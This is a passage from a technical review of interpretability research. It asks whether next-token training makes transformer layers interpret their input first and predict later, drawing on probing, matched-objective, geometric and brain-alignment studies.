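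Linear probes could read the grammar's hidden symbols from the network's internal states. On the hardest grammar, a probe with access to the last layer's states at all positions identified the lowest hidden symbols 100 per cent of the time and the ones just below the root 85.9 per cent, compared with 71.3 and 68.6 per cent in an untrained network. Information about a constituent was concentrated at or next to its last token. Symbols nearer the root became readable only in deeper layers, so the network interpreted small constituents before large ones.

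Much of the parse can still be read from the last layer, which is evidence against a predictive stage that discards the interpretation. But this is consistent with the gradient argument. Training should favor keeping information in the last layer if it helps the current prediction, and the parse helps because the constituent that has just ended restricts what can come next.

The attention patterns also resembled dynamic programming. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average effect of distance, they found that the last token of one constituent attended most strongly to the last tokens of the nearest neighbouring constituents. A parser needs exactly these links to join two small constituents into a larger one. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model which also generates text needs a second programme:

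- The first determines whether the tokens between positions i and j can form a given symbol.
- The second determines whether a given symbol can come next after position j.

The two programmes, which could be seen as interpretation and prediction respectively, are closely connected. In the toy grammar, "a b" at the start is a complete X, so a Y can come next. If the state at position 2 stores that expectation, the model can combine it at position 4 with the "a b" at positions 3 and 4 to predict c. The model must form the expectation in a layer below the one that uses it. Next-token training therefore permits a solution in which the model alternates between interpretation and prediction instead of finishing one before starting the other. Both programmes also require the same kind of attention link, so the patterns that Allen-Zhu and Li observed are not evidence that separate parts of the model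 run the two programmes. Allen-Zhu and Li also did not determine which layers run which programme.

They also trained DeBERTa, a masked model of the same size. Its accuracy just below the root was 77.5 per cent. They attribute this to the model usually needing only about 20 neighbouring tokens to restore a masked one. However, DeBERTa encodes position differently from the standard GPT model, and a GPT with similar relative positions reached 93.5 per cent. A cleaner comparison would train one architecture with each objective on the same data, such as strings generated by a Random Hierarchy Model.

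*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied next-token prediction on probabilistic grammars. Early layers accumulated local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary from which the model predicted the next token. The paper also constructed a transformer that parses grammars with two-way branching, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the text's length, and the trained models closely resembled it. This supports the view that models under ordinary training process local structure before global structure. But according to Parley, the experiments used a fixed tree shape. Varying trees, which produced two halves in Parley's own models, therefore remain untested with a loss at every token.

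### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model, which Shai and colleagues also used, produces tokens as it moves at random between hidden states, and it has no tree. In *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated data from 8,192 such sources, each with 128 hidden states and the same 16-token vocabulary. Their 16-layer transformer read several short sequences from one source and then had to continue another sequence from the same source. This required inferring both the source, or task, and the current hidden state.

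Probes recovered the hidden state at lower layers than they recovered the task's identity. Hao and colleagues also probed for the tokens 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 places back. Accuracy rose and then fell across the layers for every distance, and it peaked in later layers for more distant tokens. Attention in layers 9 to 15 depended less on where the example sequences stood in the prompt. These results suggest that the model first gathered information from nearby tokens and then formed a more abstract description of the source.

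The same paper hand-constructs a transformer that works in this order. The first layer copies the previous token to each position, the second extends this to the previous three, and the third to the previous seven, so about log₂ L layers can collect L tokens. Each layer in the next group performs one step of gradient descent, using the examples in the prompt to fit a linear rule that predicts a token from the ones before it. The model then applies the rule to the new sequence. The error from fitting the rule shrinks exponentially as the number of gradient descent layers grows.

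The construction proves that suitable weights exist, and the probes suggest that training finds something similar. The upper layers are not purely predictive, though. Identifying which source produced the prompt is still interpretation, and in the trained model this happened after the hidden state had become readable. Hao and colleagues did not measure how next-token prediction improves from layer to layer, so their evidence for order mainly concerns two kinds of interpretation, local and global.

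## The same transformer trained on different objectives

Training the same architecture on the same data with different objectives can test whether next-token prediction causes any division between layers. This is a more direct test than the experiments on artificial grammars, which mostly varied the data and kept next-token prediction as the objective.

### One architecture, three objectives

In 2019, Voita and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer in three ways. The first model learned next-token prediction (CLM). The second learned masked prediction (MLM) on 15 per cent of its tokens. The researchers hid most of these, replaced a tenth with random tokens and left another tenth unchanged. The third was the encoder of a translation system, which processes the source sentence and passes its states to a decoder that generates the translation. All three started from the same weights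 and used the same English text, taken from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. The findings also held for English–French data, smaller datasets and other starting weights.

To measure how much a hidden state reveals about a token, the researchers needed its mutual information with that token, which is hard to estimate for vectors of 512 numbers. They therefore turned the vectors into categories. At each layer they collected the states at 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped them into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. Then

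information = uncertainty about the token − uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known.

Suppose there are only two tokens, "is" and "was", equally common, and two clusters. If one cluster holds every "is" and the other every "was", the cluster determines the token and carries 1 bit of information about it. If one cluster is 90% "is" and the other is 90% "was", the information is 0.53 bits, and if both are evenly mixed, it is zero.

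| Objective | Information about the input token | Information about the output token |
|---|---|---|
| CLM | Falls steadily | Rises as the other falls |
| MLM | Falls, but recovers in the top two layers if the token was unaltered | Rises, in a more distinct second stage |
| Translation | Falls much less sharply | None to measure, as the encoder predicts no token |

Under CLM, the model loses information about the input while gaining information about the output. Under MLM, these changes form two distinct stages, which Voita and colleagues call context encoding and token reconstruction. The translation encoder shows only context encoding. These results concern the order of changes across layers, and they fit poorly with the idea that next-token prediction produces stages, because the masked model showed the clearer division.

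Part of the contrast comes from which token each model predicts at a given position. At an unaltered position, a masked model's input and output are the same token, so a single curve combines the loss of information about the input with the gain of information about the output. A causal model's input and output are different tokens, so predicting the output doesn't require its curve for the input to recover. Voita and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring the masked model separately on tokens they had replaced at random. If "table" replaced "bank", for example, information about "table" fell through the layers and information about "bank" rose, much as in the causal model. The two processes still looked more distinct in the masked model, but the difference was one of degree.

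The researchers also compared whole layers with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of states that correlate most strongly. Changing the objective changed the states much more than changing only the starting weights. The masked model and the translation encoder were closer to each other than either was to the causal model. Both read the whole sentence, and both use each position to represent or predict the token there rather than the next one, so the comparison can't show which of these features made them similar.

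### Grammar before and after a word

The identity of the current token is a crude measure of interpretation. A model that has understood a sentence may no longer need its exact words, so it could steadily lose word identity while building up something more abstract. The part of the study on grammatical tags is therefore the most useful for this question.

The tags come from combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's tag lists what it combines with on each side. In "She reads books", the tag of "reads" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning the verb takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence (S). Voita and colleagues split each tag into a left part, which concerns text the causal model has already processed, and a right part, which concerns text still to come. They took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether occurrences with similar hidden states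 also had the same left or right part.

In the causal model, the left part first became more important and then less so, while the right part gained importance. So the model built up information about the syntax of the preceding text before information about what follows, although information about single tokens showed no separate stage. This supports the view that causal language models interpret first and predict later, with a good deal of overlap.

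Another test bears on whether the upper layers still interpret the input. The researchers stopped the other tokens from attending to a chosen token at one layer and measured how much the other tokens' states changed. In the causal model, rare tokens had an unusually strong influence at every layer, including the top ones. If interpretation ended in the middle layers, we would expect little of this influence near the top. However, a top layer may also attend to an earlier token to use it directly in a prediction.

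The clusters and nearest neighbours reflect whichever properties most affect the distances between hidden states. A property can disappear from these measures and still be stored in a few directions of the vector, where a probe or an attention head could find it, so "lost" in these results means "no longer prominent". The models also differed in how long they were trained, with MLM trained for a million steps and the other two until convergence.

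### Attention on an artificial grammar

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) compares causal and masked models on the Random Hierarchy Model, the family of grammars that Parley also used. It scores each layer by how much its attention varies with tokens' roles in the parse tree.

In the six-layer causal model, the high scores were in the first two layers. When the test combined known rules in new ways, the first layer scored 0.24 and the second 0.49. When the test also changed how often symbols occurred, the first scored 0.51 and the second 0.11. In the masked model, the last layer scored highest on both tests, at 0.52 and 0.51. Liu concludes that causal models process the hierarchy early and masked models late.

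The causal model's result fits an early interpretive stage. The masked model's result is harder to reconcile with Voita and colleagues, who found that masked models encode context in the lower layers and reconstruct tokens at the top. But the two studies measure different things, since attention that follows the parse tree could help either to build the parse or to restore a token. Liu's masked model also had a second task, naming the root symbol of the tree, which could itself require the last layer to be sensitive to the hierarchy. In addition, Liu takes the two scores of 0.51 to mean that the models perform equally well, although the score describes attention, not accuracy. Liu's study is therefore weak evidence about how the objective affects the layers.

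### Larger matched pairs

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled recent comparison. It compares pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Each pair has an encoder trained with MLM and a decoder trained with CLM, which otherwise differ only in their attention masks. The encoders were better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders were better at generating text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Training the models on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens did not close the gaps.

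These scores are for whole models and do not locate input or output information in any layer. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) also report whole-model scores in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, for which they trained 38 models on matched data. But their results bear on a conjecture by Voita and colleagues that CLM prepares a model poorly for other tasks because the model discards the current token and cannot see future ones. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that MLM was generally better for classifying texts and answering questions. But on labelling single tokens, for example as names of people or places, causal models at least matched masked ones at every size and clearly beat them at 610 million parameters. CLM should do worst on this task if it destroys information about the current token. However, fine-tuning the models with attention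 in both directions may have restored some of that information.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) compared two copies of a 22-layer masked model layer by layer. Both copies were trained further on French medical text, one with MLM throughout and the other with CLM for 10 billion tokens and then MLM for 1 billion. The comparison used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. The baseline was the difference between two MLM runs with different random seeds. The copies differed by 5 to 44 times the baseline in layers 0 to 7, and by about the same amount as the baseline in the middle and upper layers.

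The detour also raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. With layers 0 to 7 frozen during the CLM phase, the score was only 59.3, whereas with layers 8 to 14 frozen it was 61.2, so the benefit depended on changes in the lower layers. This doesn't rule out that next-token training mainly changes the upper layers, where the prediction forms. Both copies ended with MLM, which could have removed a predictive stage there, and the upper layers varied so much between seeds that an effect of the objective would be hard to detect.

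The study also bears on whether the layers' contributions can be separated. Touchent and de la Clergerie copied blocks of layers from the CLM-trained model into the other model, and no block recovered more than 35 per cent of the difference on the task they tested. Copying only the lower layers made the score slightly worse. What the lower layers learned from CLM helped only in combination with upper layers that had adapted to it.

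### Adding targets and moving them

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from each position and keeps the causal mask. The gradient argument implies that next-token training gives the last layer no training signal to keep information that only later predictions need, but that adding a target for a later token does.

Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, froze models trained only on the next token and added a new final layer to predict the token after next. In Pythia 2.8B, the correct token was among the new layer's top five predictions 60.7 per cent of the time. An ordinary fine-tuned version of the model reached 77.7 per cent by predicting what would follow each likely next token. Mehra and colleagues infer that the middle layers specialise in the next token early and probably discard information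 about later ones.

The gap is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the ordinary model runs all its layers again for each candidate token, and the added layer does not. A more direct test let the added layer read a weighted mixture of all earlier layers, which should help if the upper layers had discarded something useful. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points in three of the four models and lowered it by 0.8 points in the largest. With only about 1,000 test tokens, differences of this size could be due to chance.

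Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models from scratch on the path-finding puzzle in which next-token training leaves models guessing the first step. With two possible paths, next-token models stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, while models that also predicted one further token reached 100 per cent after 500,000 examples. In a simplified two-layer version, the extra output takes its input directly from the first layer, so its training signal reaches that layer without passing through the second. The first layer then learned to attend to the goal, and the second learned to find the node that leads to it. The next-token model did not develop this pattern. In this case, the added objective produced an order between layers that next-token prediction alone did not, although both steps are part of working out the answer.

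The effect may be smaller outside such puzzles. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that multi-token training only modestly reduced the models' focus on the next token, and that the task mattered more than the training objective.

Training can also keep the same target but apply the loss at different layers. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version fine-tuned with additional next-token losses at shallow layers. A linear reader, trained separately for each layer, predicted the next token more accurately from every intermediate layer of the modified model, by up to 22 percentage points. At the final layer, the original was as good or better. The two models share an architecture, an attention mask and a target, so this is good evidence that the depth at which a prediction becomes readable depends partly on where the loss applies.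 The architecture does not force a transformer to predict late, at least for the tokens that the modified model got right early. The extra fine-tuning may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, given its size.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a text with many or all of its tokens hidden and restores them over several passes. Its training resembles MLM, except that the share of hidden tokens varies. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was trained by diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5 was trained by next-token prediction, and Dream started from Qwen2.5 and was trained further by diffusion.

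They measured the similarity between each layer's hidden states and the next layer's. In LLaDA, layers 1 to 13 changed the states very little, with cosine similarities above 0.95. Later layers changed them more, and layers 24 to 31 changed them most. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found smooth change from layer to layer in LLaDA, across tasks and with a second measure of similarity. Qwen2.5 had no early plateau like LLaDA's, and its states already changed noticeably between layers 2 and 6.

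This looks like the contrast Voita and colleagues describe between two distinct phases in a model that restores hidden tokens and a more continuous process in a model that predicts the next token. But cosine similarity measures only how far a layer turns a vector. The lower half of LLaDA, where the layers turn vectors only slightly, could be encoding context in small steps or doing very little.

Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping layers, mostly in the first 40 to 60 per cent of the network. LLaDA kept 94 per cent of its score on school mathematics problems with six of its 32 layers skipped. Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, kept 42 per cent with four skipped and 6 per cent with six. These results are only loose evidence about the layers' causal role, because solving mathematics problems needs both interpretation and prediction. They also don't show that LLaDA could do without its lower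 half, because the method skipped only isolated layers. When the researchers allowed neighbouring layers to be skipped, skipping eight layers cut the retained score from 94 to 40 per cent.

Dream's layers closely resembled those of Qwen2.5 even though its later training used diffusion, which complicates the explanation by training objective. The order of the objectives can therefore matter as much as the final one, as it did in Touchent and de la Clergerie's experiment. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in data and architecture, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to the objective alone.

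### Separating the loss from the attention mask

CLM and MLM both use the cross-entropy loss. They differ in the attention mask, the position of the target, how many positions they score (all of them under CLM, usually between 15 and 40 per cent under MLM), and whether they corrupt the input, which only MLM does. Any of these differences could change how the layers divide their work. The attention mask affects performance on its own. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Gemma models, pretrained only with causal attention, did better on most language-understanding tasks when fine-tuning let them attend in both directions. When Voita and colleagues replaced a tenth of the input tokens at random while training their causal and translation models, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared, so that influence had come from the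 clean input rather than the objective.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) gives a similar example from model behaviour. Causal models that learn "A is greater than B" often fail when the question starts from B. MLM training removes this problem, and ordinary next-token training with a causal mask also removes it if a copy of the passage with hidden tokens comes before the passage itself.

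One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the loss, though for a masked model. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) studied encoders that keep information about a token's position in the text until the second-last layer and largely drop it in the last. The key test used a model that stores position and meaning in separate parts of its hidden state. When the output head read both parts, positional information declined markedly in the last layer. When the head did not read the positional part, the decline disappeared, while the lower layers were similar in both versions. The attention mask, targets and data were the same, so the output's requirements caused the last layer to discard information. This result agrees with the gradient argument, and both establish a predictive stage of only about one layer.

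Voita and colleagues' results also include a partial control. The masked model and the translation encoder both attend in both directions, but only the masked model had a second stage in which a representation of the output token formed. Bidirectional attention alone therefore does not produce that stage. Having to predict a token at the top layer probably does, although the two models also differed in whether their input was corrupted.

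A full test would cross the attention mask with the position of the target:

| | Target predicted at its own position | Target predicted one position earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to both sides | Ordinary MLM | Masked next-token prediction |
| Attention to earlier tokens only | Causal recovery of hidden tokens | Ordinary CLM |

The two less familiar combinations are feasible. Weller and colleagues used masked next-token prediction when they converted decoders into encoders, and *WeDLM* (2025) describes a diffusion model that recovers hidden tokens with standard causal attention. The bottom row differs from ordinary CLM only in the position where the model outputs its prediction. If "bank" is hidden in "She sat on the river bank", a causal model at that position can read only "She sat on the river", the same text an ordinary CLM model has when it predicts "bank" from the position of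 "river".

All four runs would need to hide the same tokens, score the same positions and train for the same number of steps. We could then measure information about input tokens, output tokens and the two halves of the grammatical tags at each layer. Distinct stages should appear in both models in the left column if they depend on the target's position, and in both models in the top row if they depend on the mask. A fifth model, a translation encoder with causal attention, would show whether information about the syntax of earlier tokens still fades in the upper layers when the network isn't trained to predict the next token. If it did, next-token prediction would not be the cause.

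## Probes and geometric measures of what each layer encodes

Retraining a large language model on several objectives is expensive, so most evidence about large models comes from the hidden states of trained models as they process ordinary text. Probes test these states for one chosen property at a time, while geometric measures describe how the states are arranged, without choosing a property in advance.

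### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know at what depth a model distinguishes the two senses of "bank". We collect sentences that contain the word, label each one "river" or "money", run the model on them and save the hidden state h at "bank" after every layer. For each layer separately, we then fit a weight vector w and a number b so that

probability of "river" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

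is high for the river sentences and low for the others. If there are more than two classes, a softmax replaces this formula. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences it did not see in training, and its scores at all layers form a curve across depth.

If hidden states had only two numbers, the river states at one layer might lie around (2, 1) and the money states around (0, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 separates them. At the next layer, the two groups might lie around (1, 3) and (1, 0). The old probe no longer separates them, but a new one with w = (0, 1) and b = −1.5 works just as well as the old one did. Because each layer gets its own probe, the probe curve barely reflects this change. Probe curves are therefore evidence of the order in which information appears across layers, but provide little evidence of its format.

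### The dispute over BERT's layers

Before neural networks, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and identified which expressions referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to locate these steps in BERT and found them in the same order, from earlier to later layers. This order held on average, but in individual sentences BERT could resolve an ambiguity in later layers or revise a wrong decision using higher-level information.

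*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but a closer analysis of parts of speech suggested that the order was less clear-cut. The order may also partly reflect differences between the tasks. A word's part of speech often depends on its neighbours, while a pronoun may refer to something several sentences back. Hao and colleagues found that information about more distant tokens peaked in later layers.

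A more basic objection is that a network may contain information it does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's states at one layer and measuring the damage to its word predictions. Probes could read broad part-of-speech classes with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but when the input words were visible, removing this information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. Removing information about names of people and places also did the most harm at layer 11, with a loss of 31 percentage points. So the layer where a property is easiest to read can be far from the layer where the output depends on it most.

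Probes can also succeed on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard statistical analysis showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The equivalent test for a language model is to train the same probe on copies of the network with random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than random guessing on every layer of BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the results were distinguishable only in the middle layers.

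Probes can often read a word's part of speech from random layers because the word's identity often settles its part of speech, and random layers pass that identity on. In Pythia 160M, a small next-token model, a probe predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the token embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. With random layers on top, the R² fell only to about 0.38. A layer's contribution is therefore its advantage over a random network, not over chance. For parts of speech, this correction shrinks the peak in the middle layers but doesn't move it.

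Even if BERT does process text as a pipeline, every step in it is part of interpreting the input, so the pipeline doesn't show when prediction begins. BERT is also trained to predict masked tokens rather than the next token.

### Intermediate layers of next-token models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's states as summaries of whole texts and tested them on 32 tasks, including classifying, grouping and reranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The advantage ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Like the word-sense probe of Lad and colleagues, this result fits a predictive stage that makes the upper layers less suitable for other uses. But even where the advantage was largest, the last layer still held most of the information the tasks needed.

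It is less clear whether next-token training causes this middle-layer advantage, because it also appeared in BERT, which learns to restore hidden words. Skean and colleagues conclude from a comparison of image models that next-token (or next-patch) training is the driving factor. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, was best in its middle layers, while four image models with other objectives improved all the way to the last layer. However, two of those four learned to restore hidden patches, much as BERT restores hidden words, yet they lacked BERT's middle-layer advantage.

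Research on similarity between languages also points to a late change. A review in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that correlations between languages in multilingual models grew until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then declined, so the last layers seem to return to a language-specific form.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a more abstract property, whether an answer is correct. They put a question and a candidate answer in the prompt and saved the state at the last token. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one. The mean of these 50 differences gives a direction, and

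score of a new answer = direction · hidden state.

A logistic probe trained on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points of this method. The answer is already in the prompt, so its correctness is a property of the text the model has read so far.

In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer was 56 to 70 per cent of the way through the network. On a set of science questions in Gemma 2 2B, selecting answers with the direction was correct 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the model's most probable answer. The state seems to contain information about correctness that the model's output doesn't use.

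The range of depths is uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues tested only nominal depths from 60 to 90 per cent, so an earlier layer might have done as well or better. The 56 per cent depth comes from Llama 3.2 1B, where they used a small validation set to select the layer. That layer scored 44.7 per cent on the test questions, while the same method scored 53.2 per cent at three-quarters depth. In two of the models, the directions for different kinds of question were nearly perpendicular, so "correctness" may be several properties. The study is reasonable evidence that such properties are easier to read at around two-thirds depth than near the top, but it can't show where they first appear.

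### Intrinsic dimension

A string wound through a room extends in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the string, specifies any point on it. For a layer of a language model, the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways hidden states vary around a typical state.

One can estimate it from distances to neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r to the power d. To take in twice as many neighbours, one must multiply the distance by 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. If r(k) is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, then

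d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r(2k) / r(k)).

If the 32nd neighbour of a state is at distance 10 and the 64th at 10.7, the estimate is 0.693 / 0.068, or about 10.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used a more exact version called GRIDE. If points are evenly spread in each neighbourhood, the ratio μ = r(2k) / r(k) has the probability density

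f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1)],

where B is the beta function. GRIDE chooses the d that makes the ratios at all points most likely. With k = 1, this is simply the number of points divided by the sum of ln μ. A very small k mostly measures noise, and a very large one picks up the curvature of the whole cloud, so the researchers looked for a range in which the estimate was stable. It was usually near k = 32.

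They studied five next-token models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three collections of text and analysed the state at the last token. The intrinsic dimension of these states was in the tens, although each state has 4,096 numbers. In every model except OPT, the dimension rose to a peak that began at layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 (about 20 to 63 per cent depth). In OPT the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23.

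The peak depended on both training and meaningful text. It was absent in untrained models and grew during training, and it largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words. They also compared which texts were neighbours at different layers, using

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) × sum over all texts of the rank in layer B of the text's nearest neighbour in layer A.

This measure is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and close to 1 if they are no nearer in B than random texts. Nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped the texts by something other than their surface form. The peak layers of different models grouped the texts in similar ways.

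Probes recovered sentence length less accurately around the start of the peak. During the peak, they came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong order and out-of-place words (as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility"). In OPT, both the peak and this near-best accuracy came later than in the other four models. This shared delay is better evidence that the two are connected than their shared position in the other models, since many things could change at the same depth. The probes performed at chance with shuffled labels, which rules out memorisation by the probe but not the possibility that a random network would preserve the same information.

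Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model passes through a distinct phase of abstract processing rather than refining its representation gradually. This supports the view that interpretation comes before prediction, with two reservations. First, they left out three grammatical tasks on which the probes did almost perfectly at every layer, so some grammatical information showed no transition. Second, once the syntactic and semantic probes reached their best accuracy, they mostly stayed there up to the last layer. The later layers apparently add a prediction while keeping the interpretation readable. Information about which words the text contained also tended to recover after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

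When the peak began in an earlier layer, next-token prediction tended to be better (the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). Cheng and colleagues suggest that interpreting the input early leaves more layers for refining the prediction. But the correlation is based on 15 combinations of model and text collection, from only five models, and OPT's late peak could account for much of it.

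### Compression in the middle layers

The middle layers can also look strongly compressed. Skean and colleagues arranged the states of all tokens in one text as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the rows extend in different directions. With p_j as the share of σ_j² in the sum of all the squares,

entropy = −Σ p_j ln p_j.

The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the squared length. It dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers and then recovered, but stayed high in BERT.

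Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced this drop to the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. In the middle layers, its state becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of the other tokens. They prove that the largest direction has a share of at least M / (M + R), where M is the squared length of the first token's state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all other states.

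In a text of 100 tokens where the first state has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 1, M is 1,000,000 and R is 99, so one direction has at least 99.99 per cent of the squared length. The entropy is then close to zero whatever the other 99 states contain. This also resolves the apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who compared the last tokens of many texts, where the very large first state never appears. The entropy compares the tokens within one text, so the matrix as a whole can look compressed while the states of ordinary tokens become richer.

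The researchers confirmed the cause of the entropy drop by removing the first-layer MLP's output to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits. Attention heads also stopped concentrating on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Because that token's value vector is close to zero, a head that concentrates on it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

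From these patterns Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases:

| Phase | Relative depth | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | Spread over many tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | Mostly on the first token, so little mixing |
| Refine | 85–100% | Focused on particular positions, such as the previous token |

The pattern appeared in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, although in some the mixing phase lasted only one layer. Performance also varied with the phases. On multiple-choice science questions, linear probes were most accurate at 25 to 75 per cent depth and then declined. When the researchers instead applied the model's own unembedding to intermediate states, accuracy on the same questions stayed flat until 40 to 60 per cent depth and then rose sharply.

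These results are stronger evidence that interpretation comes before prediction than that the network has the three proposed phases. Prediction started to improve around the middle of the network, well inside the compression phase, so neither of the proposed boundaries between phases marks the change from interpretation to prediction. The ablation shows what causes the compression, but not that compression helps the model interpret its input.

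There is also evidence that a next-token model doesn't need this compression. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in an ordinary transformer but no clear compression in models with gated attention. In those models, a gate can reduce a head's output directly, so the head has less need for an attention sink. Mamba, a next-token model without attention, had a fairly flat entropy curve in the experiments of Skean and colleagues. The compression therefore seems to depend on how a model's attention works, and next-token training alone does not produce it.

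### Comparison with the human brain

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) compared the layers of Pythia 6.9B and three sizes of OPT by how well they predict brain activity. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. The researchers then fitted a linear map from each layer's states to the activity at each small region of the brain.

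Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. The correlation across layers was between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models. In OPT 1.3B, which has 24 layers, layer 17 predicted brain activity best. A tuned lens, a learned linear map from each layer to the model's final output, was used to follow the next-token prediction. Its error began to fall sharply at layer 17 too. In Pythia, the change was more gradual.

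Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a phase of abstraction followed by one of prediction. They argue that the model resembles the brain because it builds abstract features rather than because it predicts words, since the layers that are best at predicting words fit the brain less well. They also checked that the architecture alone did not determine the match. During Pythia's training, the layer that best fit the brain and the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension both moved, and both ended at layer 13 of 32.

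The high correlations are limited evidence, because neighbouring layers are very similar and any two curves that rise and then fall at about the same depth will correlate strongly. With another measure of dimension, based on how evenly the variance is spread, the correlation in Pythia was −0.05. In OPT, the brain fit started to fall just as the prediction started to improve. This is stronger evidence that the stages occur in order, and it does not depend on a list of linguistic labels, but it comes from two model families and three listeners.

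### Available and ready

None of these measures shows whether the rest of the model can use what a probe reads. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, address this by using the model's later layers to read the state. They gave 16 models short Python programs whose result was a single digit. They used a linear probe at every layer to read the correct digit from the state at the end of the prompt. The answer counts as "available" from the first layer where the probe succeeds.

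The researchers then ran the model on a second prompt, which contained the question but not the program. They replaced the state at its last position with the saved state from the same layer and let the remaining layers run. To remove any preference for particular digits, they subtracted the scores the model gave on the second prompt without the replacement. The answer is "ready" at the first layer where both this method and the probe give the right digit.

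In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the answer became ready on average 10.7 layers after it became available, a gap of about 38 per cent of the model's depth. Across all the models, the gap ranged from 24 to 42 per cent. This is evidence of a separation in format, since the model seems to hold the answer for many layers before the answer is in a form that later layers can turn into output.

Some of the gap comes from the method. The gap cannot be negative, because an answer is by definition never ready before it is available, and a probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right by luck at an early layer, which widens the gap. The main findings still held when the researchers required success at two or three layers in a row. A harder problem is that the second prompt removes the program, which later layers can still attend to in a normal run. A state may therefore fail the test because the model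 has not finished processing the program, even if the state's format is already suitable. The gap probably reflects both a change of format and unfinished interpretation.

Some available answers were usable much earlier than the test suggests. For programs whose answer never became ready and on which the later layers did not settle on a digit, the researchers took the state from the layer where the answer first became available and inserted it into the last few layers. This produced the correct digit in 22 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the type of program. The later layers can also turn a ready answer into a wrong output. Reinserting the earlier state at a later layer corrected 47.8 per cent of these errors on average.

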